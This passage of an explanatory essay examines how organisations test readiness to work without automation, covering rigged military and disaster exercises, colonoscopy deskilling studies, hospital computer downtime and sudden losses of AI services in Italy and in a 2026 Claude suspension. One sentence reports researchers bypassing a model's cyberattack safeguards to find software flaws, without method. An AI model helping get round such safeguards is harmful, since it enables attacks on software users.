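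Simulators can add the confusion, as long as the pilots don't know what is coming. The American training rule now covers false airspeed readings, but in 2013 NASA researchers found that pilots who had learned to handle abnormal events in predictable training might not respond as well when the same events came unexpectedly. Instructors can vary the fault and its timing, and occasionally run a session in which nothing fails. Bainbridge's objection to faked failures is weaker in a simulator. At the chemical plant, operators could run the column by hand on announced days. In the simulator, the AI could shut down because of a false sensor reading, which they would have to find before they could safely adjust a valve.

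## Military and emergency exercises that reported too much readiness

Ebbatson found that airline pilots can pass their annual licence check and still be weak at flying by hand. Large military and emergency exercises can mislead more seriously. Organisers sometimes arrange an exercise so that nobody can fail it. Other exercises reveal serious weaknesses that nobody repairs. People often confuse these two failures, although they need different remedies. The first needs an independent referee, and the second needs someone with the money and authority to act on the findings.

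Suppose half of all organisations are ready for an emergency, and that 90% of the ready organisations and 30% of the unready ones pass a demanding exercise. An organisation that passes then has a 75% chance of being ready. If the exercise is scripted so that everyone passes, the chance stays at 50%.

### Millennium Challenge: a fleet sunk and restored

In the summer of 2002, 13,500 American service members took part in Millennium Challenge, a $250 million war game that combined computer simulations with live forces. U.S. Joint Forces Command ran it to test new ideas for winning wars quickly through better information and coordination. The Blue side played an American force in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the Red side, a hostile force in the Gulf. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had promised that Red would be able to win.

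*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reports that the game began with an ultimatum from Blue that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper therefore expected an attack and struck first. Red fired missiles from land, aircraft and commercial ships, and sent in speedboats loaded with explosives. The attack sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in perhaps ten minutes.

*Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002) reports that the controllers then changed the result. A retired naval officer had judged that Blue lost major warships and four amphibious ships. The controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper wrote that they based their figure on the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue.

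Kernan gave good reasons for continuing the exercise at a briefing published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Live troops were due to make landings and had their transport aircraft for only 36 hours. The chemical plant's supervisor might face a similar choice if operators lost control of the column after 20 minutes of manual running. Switching the AI back on would be right, as long as the record showed that manual control had lasted only 20 minutes.

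Kernan also gave reasons to doubt that the original defeat was realistic. The live ships had to use training lanes near the coast, and the simulation copied their positions, so Blue's fleet was much closer to shore than the Navy would normally have kept it. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because they kept attacking civilian traffic. Van Riper's victory is therefore weak evidence of how a real fleet would have fared.

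The controllers' later interventions were a bigger problem. From 29 July, the exercise director sent orders to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Controllers had Red turn on air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and forbade it to shoot at aircraft carrying troops. When Blue could not gather enough force to attack four disputed islands, they scripted a surrender on two of them. They also scripted the Red commander's location each day until his planned death on 9 August, because Blue could not find him. Van Riper calculated that Blue had fired 67 more missile interceptors than it could have owned, even if deliveries had run a year early.

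U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the experiment the most extensive and realistic assessment of the organisers' ideas to date. Yet the same report, as quoted by Zenko, admits that "the end state was scripted" and that the scripting ensured a Blue victory. The public had to wait years to read this, and even longer to read Van Riper's own report. The Pentagon released part of his report in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

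Van Riper already distrusted the ideas being assessed and believed the command had misreported an earlier war game, so he was not a neutral witness. But the organisers conceded his main charge. They also did not approve everything they tested. Kernan said that only two of the four main ideas were ready to go forward.

A critique in War on the Rocks, co-written by a member of the Red team, attributes much of the trouble to combining a discussion game, an experiment and a live exercise, which each have different needs. An experiment has to allow for failure, while a live exercise has to give thousands of troops something useful to do before their aircraft leave.

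### Hurricane Pam: a warning 13 months early

In July 2004, more than 300 officials met in Louisiana to work through Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that put most of New Orleans under 10 to 20 feet of water and killed about 60,000 people. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005.

Pam's organisers had only 53 days to prepare, so they used the exercise to write the plan rather than to test an existing one, as planners usually do. Sean Fontenot, who had led the state's planning, explained this at the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' hearing *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), and said there was no formal evaluation because there was not yet a plan to test.

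*Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report on Katrina, describes how a lack of money narrowed the exercise. FEMA thought the original proposal cost too much, so state officials dropped six subjects, including evacuation before the storm. Witnesses defended dropping evacuation, saying other plans already covered it. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports that the planners had also intended to simulate a breach in the levees, the banks that keep water out of the city. In the reduced version, water only flowed over the top of the levees, but Katrina broke through some of them.

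Even so, Pam gave officials an alarming and largely accurate picture of what was coming. The main failure was in the follow-up. Officials postponed a session planned for September 2004 because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. *Hurricane Katrina*, the committee's full report, concluded that Louisiana should have thought more about filling such gaps itself.

Transport planners did not meet until late July 2005, when they judged their work on buses and passengers less than 10% done. The city's emergency chief told them he had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. The planners set a target of 600 buses and 1,200 drivers, to be in place 50 hours before a storm arrived. No level of government arranged these buses and drivers. The contractor delivered a hurried draft of the transport plan two days before Katrina.

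Pam's participants had designed a "lily-pad" system, in which one group of rescuers would take people to the nearest dry ground and another would move them on to medical care. During Katrina, rescue crews got thousands of people to dry ground, but many then waited for days without food or water because there was no transport to take them further.

### Exercise Cygnus: a finding left in the queue

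British officials received a similar warning in October 2016 from Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe influenza pandemic. They concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient to cope with one. The government did not publish their report until 2020, after Covid-19 had arrived.

In its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) found that many of the improvements were still unfinished when the pandemic began. Officials had paused some of the work so they could prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. This was understandable because the exit had a date, but always putting scheduled events first can indefinitely delay fixes for emergencies whose timing is unknown.

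Participants in Cygnus also paid little attention to stopping the disease from spreading, because the scenario began when influenza was already widespread. They practised coping with large numbers of sick and dead people. Britain could have carried out every recommendation from the exercise and still lacked a plan for mass testing or a lockdown.

The Inquiry wants governments to publish a report within three months of each exercise and, within six months, an action plan setting out who will do what. This would make known weaknesses harder to forget, but it would do less about weaknesses that the exercise scenario didn't cover.

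### How weak exercises earn good marks

Organisers often evaluate their own exercises. Myers (2002), an analyst at the command that ran the war game, wrote in *Millennium Challenge 2002* that most participants judged it a success and that several of its findings called for immediate investment. Madhu Beriwal, whose company ran Pam, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that responders to Katrina used about 75% of Pam's innovations, though she called the count non-scientific. Both may have been right, but neither had much reason to look for evidence against their own project. An AI supplier that helps run a withdrawal drill has a more awkward conflict of interest, because a successful drill shows that the customer can manage without the supplier.

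Advance notice also makes an exercise easier to pass. Van Riper complained that Red had to work around set windows and advance notification for its ballistic missiles because the simulation was connected to real military systems. A defender who knows when an attack will come can prepare for it, as a power station's owner can for an announced black-start test.

It is easier to count who attended an exercise than to judge how well they performed. When the Hurricane Pam exercise ended, FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004) announced "great progress" and reported that 50 organisations had faced the scenario. But one of the exercise's designers told Senate investigators that poor attendance by senior decision-makers had greatly reduced its value. He thought that FEMA's director, the governor and the mayor could have reached binding agreements if they had taken part. A FEMA official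 who had helped run the exercise was more satisfied and said that those present could take its findings back to their superiors.

People may also soften a result to protect their careers. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, which Japan lost, Japanese officers played a war game in which several of their aircraft carriers sank. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002), the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors.

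But defeat doesn't always damage a career. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, who commanded Blue when it lost its fleet in Millennium Challenge, became a four-star general soon afterwards. He told Zenko that his superiors must have decided he had learned something. Bell later set up at least 20 "red teams", groups that challenge a plan by thinking like an opponent. Stories like his might encourage honest drills more than a written promise that nobody will suffer for a bad result.

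### Plans that mainly reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called some disaster plans "fantasy documents". He studied plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating the area around a nuclear plant and surviving a nuclear war. The planners had little relevant experience, so they treated an unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of something they knew. Clarke argued that the plans did more to persuade the public and regulators that someone was in control than to guide a response. He did not think the planners were necessarily lying, since people can believe their own fantasies.

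Pam's draft plan was partly a fantasy in this sense. Its rescue and medical sections guided real work during Katrina, but it also assumed that school and city buses would carry people who had no cars. An organisation's plan for losing its AI could make a similar assumption, such as "staff will revert to manual procedures", when nobody has checked which staff know how. A plan to restart a power grid has the same weakness if it relies on certified generators that freeze in a storm.

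It is hard to tell from the text alone whether a plan is a fantasy or merely unfinished. An honest exercise can help people find out, but a rigged one makes matters worse because managers can then say they have tested the plan.

### Whether exercises improve the real response

Even a scripted exercise can be worth running. Wayne Fairley of FEMA told senators that officials at different levels of government had learned about one another's capabilities from Pam. Afterwards, Louisiana reorganised its emergency plan so that state agencies dealt directly with their federal counterparts. Millennium Challenge exposed faults in the simulation, and Van Riper conceded that it had perhaps helped to develop some procedures, as long as people treated it as training. These benefits don't require the outcome to be in doubt, but a scripted exercise can't certify that anyone is ready.

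Research on whether exercises improve later performance is weak. In *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (2017), Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues reviewed the published studies and found that participants generally reported gaining knowledge and confidence. Few studies checked whether participants or their organisations did better in a real emergency. A rigged exercise can also raise confidence, so confidence is poor evidence of later performance.

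Better studies are difficult because disasters are rare and no two are alike. Nuclear plants' diesel generators have started in hundreds of real emergencies, but the Pam exercise could be checked against only one disaster, Hurricane Katrina. There were also few similar exercises to compare Pam with. PBS (2006) reports that only two of more than 200 homeland security exercises listed in 2004 were hurricane drills.

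Pam's planners assumed that 36% of people would leave before the storm. Early estimates for Katrina were 80 to 90%. Beriwal gave most of the credit to weather forecasters and the media, but thought that Pam's frightening projected death toll had also spurred officials to act. She may be right, but we can't know how many people would have left if the exercise had never taken place.

A company with many offices could get better evidence of whether its drills work. It could choose half the offices at random to practise working without AI, then compare how the two halves cope with the next real outage.

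## Hospitals: colonoscopy with the AI switched off, and drills without computers

In a trial that began in late 2021, four Polish clinics used AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel, but only on some days. On the days without AI, the same doctors found growths in fewer patients than they had before the clinics introduced it, and researchers disagree about why. Hospitals also lose whole computer systems to maintenance, faults and cyberattacks, so they have experience working on paper.

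### How the AI helps, and how to score a doctor

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing it. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI analyses the live video and draws a box around anything suspicious, and the doctor decides whether it is a real growth and whether to remove it. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients. AI raised the detection rate by a relative 20%, mainly by helping doctors find very small growths.

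The usual score is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. The score is crude, because a doctor who finds one adenoma and misses three gets the same credit as one who finds all four.

### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared unaided colonoscopies from about three months before the AI arrived with those from about three months after. The AI switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the doctors could not save it for difficult patients. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the AI arrived, to give the doctors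 time to get used to it.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Once it was in use, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A 6.0-point fall means the doctors missed every adenoma in one extra patient out of 17.

After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). From a starting rate of 28.4%, that is a fall to about 21.5%, with an interval of roughly 17% to 26%.

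On the days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%), which was no better than they had done without it a few months earlier.

### Rival explanations

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the doctors may have been busier, noting that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382. But those figures cover only diagnostic examinations. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which gave the clinics room for more diagnostic patients. The doctors may therefore have seen diagnostic patients in place of screening patients, rather than doing nearly twice as much work.

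That exchange could also have skewed the comparison, because many of the extra patients came from the waiting list and may have had a lower risk of adenomas. Johan Hulleman, who studies human reliance on AI at Manchester University, told Michigan Public (2025) that differences in the patients' ages might explain part of the fall. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and only 14.8% of younger ones. But for age alone to cause a six-point fall, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points, and the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, and this should have pushed the rate up.

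A bigger gap is that the clinics had no recorded reason for referral for 37% of patients. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which doctors found larger polyps (growths on the bowel lining) in 56% of patients who had come for a check after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of those who had come with symptoms. So a hidden change in the mix of Polish patients could account for some of the fall, though it would have to be large to account for all of it.

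The result also depends heavily on a few people. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, and the men's fall could easily be chance. The women did about a quarter of the later unaided examinations but accounted for about two-thirds of the shortfall. The clinics that started with the highest rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those clinics may have had a lucky few months before they introduced the AI and then returned to normal. That could explain the differences between clinics, but it doesn't explain the fall in the combined rate well, because nobody had picked these clinics for their high rates.

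*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises another objection, that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas declined significantly. The first part of this is weak. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, but the decline was not significant because the measure is noisier.

The second part is stronger, because the number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same at about 0.06 per examination. If the loss was real, it was mostly in less dangerous growths. This fits the idea that doctors had begun to leave very small growths to the AI, which helps most with those. It also suggests that patients may have been harmed less than a six-point fall implies.

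None of these rival explanations convincingly accounts for the whole fall, but several could have contributed at once. A before-and-after comparison can't separate them, and the researchers had no clinics without AI to compare against. They also had no record of withdrawal time, which is how long each doctor spent looking while drawing the camera out, so they couldn't tell whether the doctors had started to hurry.

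### Lost skill or less attention

Hulleman and Osmani both doubted that doctors could lose a skill in three months after using it for more than 25 years. The doctors' continued practice supports this doubt, since they did 648 of the study's unaided examinations after the AI arrived, only about a fifth fewer than before. The pilots in Mengelkoch's experiment kept most of their skill at controlling the aircraft by hand after four months without flying.

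A lapse of attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using AI for colonoscopy, and another in which doctors reading mammograms did worse when they expected AI support. In a letter to the same journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with AI may instead spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or judging what they find, which could be a good use of their time as long as the AI is available.

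The cause matters for anyone planning a fallback, because a doctor who has stopped looking carefully might recover within days once the AI is gone, but one who has lost the skill needs retraining.

### Later results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen and colleagues tested a longer withdrawal. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after giving it up. The researchers counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is quicker than waiting for a laboratory to confirm an adenoma. The Norwegian percentages therefore can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

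| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group got significantly worse after it stopped using the AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely in that group, though a smaller one is still possible.

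The Norwegian study may not refute the Polish finding. The AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors while it was on, so they may have relied on it very little. The study also left out polyps under 5 mm, which may have accounted for much of the Polish loss. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden some loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

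Timing may also explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI has gone. If so, an organisation that withdraws AI permanently could recover, but a sudden outage would come while people were still used to having it.

A Japanese centre found no significant decline in its doctors' unaided detection rates even while they were using AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed the doctors for three years with AI in half of the examination rooms, and compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In unaided examinations, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who had started with low rates did not change significantly.

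But the patients in the two groups may have been less similar than they looked. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the other. Taishi Okumura, who led the study, wrote in *Reply to Henry and East* that unmeasured differences between the patients were the more likely explanation, since cancers of that size would be hard to miss with or without AI. Okumura also warned that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy differ too much in their periods, populations and methods to allow firm conclusions.

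Evidence from other specialties is thinner. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed research on how AI affects doctors' reasoning and appraised nine main studies. Only the Polish one measured how well doctors worked unaided after a period with AI. A large Swedish trial of breast screening, for example, found that AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial compared AI-supported reading with standard reading, so it can't show whether radiologists who had got used to the AI could still manage without it.

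Outside medicine, Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A decade of disuse is much more likely to erode skill than three months of alternating days, and it is closer to what the chemical plant's operators would face.

### Why the days without AI mattered

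The Polish clinics needed both their results from before the AI arrived and the scheduled days without it to see that unaided work had got worse. If they had left the AI on every day, they would have seen detection go from 28.4% to 25.3%, a change small enough to be chance, and would not have known that the unaided rate was 22.4%. If they had kept no earlier results, they would have compared 25.3% with 22.4% and credited the AI with a gain of about three points.

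Budzyń and colleagues think the same mistake may have affected some trials of AI in colonoscopy. If using AI makes doctors worse on the days without it, a trial that compares those days with AI days will exaggerate the AI's benefit. In Poland, the AI looked helpful by one comparison and useless by the other, so the effect could be large.

The schedule was also easy to run because it used the same doctors, rooms and cameras. However, it took more than a thousand examinations to detect a loss of this size. The chemical plant could copy the schedule by running the column manually on chosen dates and comparing its product with records from before the AI. Managers should start keeping those records before they install an AI system, because they can't collect them afterwards.

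Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule "AI-off practice" and to report results with and without AI separately. Two Israeli doctors, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, proposed similar sessions for trainees in a letter published alongside. There is good reason to measure both, but the Polish study gives little reason to think that practice alone would prevent a loss of skill. The doctors in that study were already doing 47% of their examinations without AI, far more than most practice schedules would require, and their unaided detection still fell. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

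In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said the study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. The original paper suggests randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without AI, in random order. Such a trial could show whether the loss is real, but the gaps between phases would need to be long enough for any effect of the AI to wear off.

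### When the records disappear

Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire pointed out to the Science Media Centre that a cyberattack could take AI away from doctors who had got used to it. Such an attack could also take away the electronic health record, the system in which staff read patients' histories, order tests and prescribe drugs. Hospitals call any period without it "downtime". In *Understanding the scope of downtime threats*, Larsen, Rao and Sasangohar write that an unexpected failure forces staff to switch rapidly to "rarely-practiced, paper-based methods".

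Staff then have to pass on each order by hand or telephone and match every form, blood sample and result to the right patient. In *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says*, Davis describes a study of three years of safety reports from a large American health system. Of the 76 reports linked to downtime, about half involved the laboratory and 14.5% involved giving medication. The largest difficulty in the laboratory was identifying patients. In many cases the department had no downtime procedure, or staff had not followed the one they had.

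Those 76 reports, out of more than 80,000 in the database, don't show that downtime is rarely dangerous. We can't calculate the risk without knowing how many hours the system was down, and staff struggling with paper may have had little time to file reports.

A closer check of the paperwork found errors more often. When the intensive-care record system at King's College Hospital in London failed, staff moved all prescribing to paper, working from offline copies of the patients' charts. An abstract by Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019) for the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* compares the paper charts of 47 patients with their electronic prescriptions and reports 26 medication errors and one missing allergy. Pharmacists had double-checked the copies, but not consistently, because of when the failure happened. A drill on a weekday morning, with every pharmacist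 at work, would probably not have revealed the inconsistent checking.

Other measured effects are smaller. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review, cites a comparison in which patients exposed to downtime spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital after surgery. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, a study in Sweden, found that workload rose substantially but the effect on crowding varied. Staff evidently absorbed some of the disruption by working harder, which they could not keep up indefinitely.

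### What hospitals rehearse

Planned maintenance gives hospitals a limited live test. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that took its system down from 2:00 to 3:30 a.m. after notifying every department. Staff used an emergency program to issue 22 prescriptions, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds each. This showed that the emergency program worked, but only at a quiet hour and with everyone prepared.

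Simulations can cover busier periods. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* describes a 2026 exercise for staff of Yongin Severance Hospital, a South Korean hospital with about 3,500 outpatient visits a day. Seven simulated patients went through registration, consultation, tests, prescription and payment while the record and ordering systems were down. The scenario assumed that the hospital's network and internal messaging, which the emergency prescription program relied on, still worked.

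*When all computers shut down*, an account of a major cyberattack on a general hospital, reports that staff lost the emails and contact lists stored on the hospital's computers and needed another way to reach everyone, from managers to nurses. The paper's checklist for other hospitals includes blank paper records in every department, spare laptops, training in keeping records by hand and a simulated attack.

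American academic hospitals have had shared guidance on unplanned downtime since 2017, when AMC PSO, a patient-safety organisation connected with Harvard's teaching hospitals, published *EHR Downtime*. Each hospital may accept, change or reject the recommendations. *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, a study of a major hospital computer failure, goes further and recommends that hospitals deliberately take services down to test their backups. Staff in areas with clear, agreed workarounds, such as the surgical wards, thought the failure posed little risk to safety. They may have been right, but a count of errors like the one at King's would be better evidence.

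### Outages that outlast the drill

A German university hospital rehearsed a much longer outage of 72 hours. According to *Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals*, staff spent eight months examining every process that depended on computers and preparing paper replacements where necessary. The pharmacy, laboratory, radiology department and computer centre then practised for the outage, while the hospital's crisis team directed the response. Of the participants, 85% rated the exercise as worthwhile.

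The same study notes that cyberattacks in recent years have impaired hospitals for weeks or months. A four-week outage would last more than nine times as long as the German scenario and about 450 times as long as the 90-minute maintenance window. Very long outages also cause problems that rarely arise in shorter ones. In the attack described in *When all computers shut down*, senior doctors at every station had to help decide which patients to treat and which to send elsewhere. They considered the medical need for each examination and the risk and complexity of doing it without computers. A hospital can postpone routine scans for three days without much difficulty, but after three weeks some of the waiting patients may be seriously ill.

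Paper records also pile up. Suppose a hospital with 3,500 outpatient visits a day kept its clinics fully open on paper for 15 working days. Staff would have 52,500 visits to enter into the restored system. At three minutes each, that would take more than 2,600 hours, and each prescription they copied could introduce the kind of mistake found at King's. By contrast, staff had only 22 prescriptions to deal with after the 90-minute maintenance window.

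A hospital couldn't reasonably switch off its records for a month as a rehearsal, but it could start a simulation on an imaginary tenth day, with tired staff, a shortage of forms, a list of postponed patients and a stack of paper records to enter. It would still need separate drills for the first few hours, because a simulation that starts late leaves them out. Exercise Cygnus also started late and missed the beginning of its emergency.

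## Sudden losses of AI services: Italy in 2023 and the Claude suspension of June 2026

Customers of a commercial AI service may lose it without warning, whereas the Polish clinics knew in advance which days they would work without AI. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot ChatGPT, and in June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, switched off the two newest to comply with a government order. Researchers can treat such events as natural experiments, in which something outside their control changes conditions for some people and not for others. Italy's block is the better natural experiment because developers in neighbouring countries kept their access.

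### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's public release, the Italian authority acted against it, citing privacy concerns. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disabled access for users in Italy and restored it on 28 April. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used public records from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, to compare 1,786 software developers in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. Their method, difference in differences, subtracts the change in the unaffected countries from the change in Italy. If output fell by 5% in Italy and by 3% in the other countries over the same days, the estimated effect of the ban would be a fall of two percentage points.

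They reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. That figure covers only releases (finished versions of a program that other people can install) by developers who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day 2.4% of those developers published a release, or about 23 of the roughly 960 in Italy, so a 50% fall amounts to about a dozen fewer releases a day. It was the only statistically significant result among the eight effects they estimated for those two days. Eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time.

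Many Italians looked for a way round the block. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals where its users are, averaged about 9% above the expected level that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that output fell while developers were restoring their access and recovered once they had it. If so, the recovery doesn't show that anyone had learned to manage without ChatGPT. An organisation running a withdrawal drill would have to watch for similar workarounds, such as staff using an AI on their own phones to finish the day's work.

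The main finding changed when *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the first paper. The new study covered more than 36,000 developers over four working days on each side of the ban, and added Spain to the comparison. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall effect on whether a developer produced anything on a given day. Less experienced developers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became more active, by about two percentage points from a base of 23%. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these developers suggested. Experienced developers closed fewer issues (the bug reports and requests on a project's to-do list), though that result was only weakly significant.

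Kreitmeir and Raschky argue that the ban helped beginners because ChatGPT often gave them bad advice about code that they could not recognise as bad. They cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

### A second study that disagrees

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Code* that output fell most among beginners. They followed developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four weeks during it and four weeks after. Output, measured by the number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% in Italy during the ban. Among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. The output of more experienced users did not change significantly.

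Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their longer window, because software takes weeks to design, write and test. This can't be the whole explanation, because their own weekly estimates show a 7.9% fall in the first week of the ban, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall. The studies also used different comparison countries and defined beginners differently, and either choice might matter. After the first week the estimated falls were 3%, 1% and 7%, so it isn't clear that developers either adapted or fell further behind.

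It is also uncertain what the developers used in place of ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, a paid AI tool that completes code, was still available. Output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects written in other languages. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if some developers had switched to Copilot. To check whether VPNs had distorted their results, Bonabi and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the first week, when they assumed few people would have set one up. But Kreitmeir and Raschky found that searches for VPNs jumped that same week.

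These results are now mostly of historical interest. In early 2023, ChatGPT was a chat window from which developers copied code, and nearly all of them had worked without it the previous autumn, much as the ENEOS operators had recently run the column by hand. A developer who has spent years directing AI agents, and may be reluctant to work without them, would have to return to a kind of work they no longer do. The studies are still useful for showing how to measure a withdrawal and how hard that is. Two teams studied the same ban using the same website's records and disagreed on whether beginners did better or worse.

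### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws.

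On Friday 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including American citizens, whom the order did not cover.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the order arrived. The public notices that followed survive on two outage-tracking websites, in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) and *Netlify incident* (2026).

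| Date and US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order |
| 12 June, 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 12 June, 11:04 p.m. | Notion, which makes office software, announces that it has disabled Fable 5 |
| 13 June, 4:25 a.m. | Netlify, a web-hosting company, reports that customers' requests to Fable 5 are failing |
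| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations have Mythos 5 back |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own platforms |

Anthropic announced the suspension about three and a half hours after it received the order. Amazon's cloud service, which resells Claude, also revoked access for its customers in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The government issued the order under existing export-control law, not under one of the dedicated shutdown powers that legislators have proposed. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for customers, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

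The order took effect even though Anthropic thought it was a mistake. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much less capable, and found that all could reproduce the one attack demonstration in the Amazon report. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if the finding is right, moving customers to an older model that could do the same thing did little to reduce the danger that worried the government.

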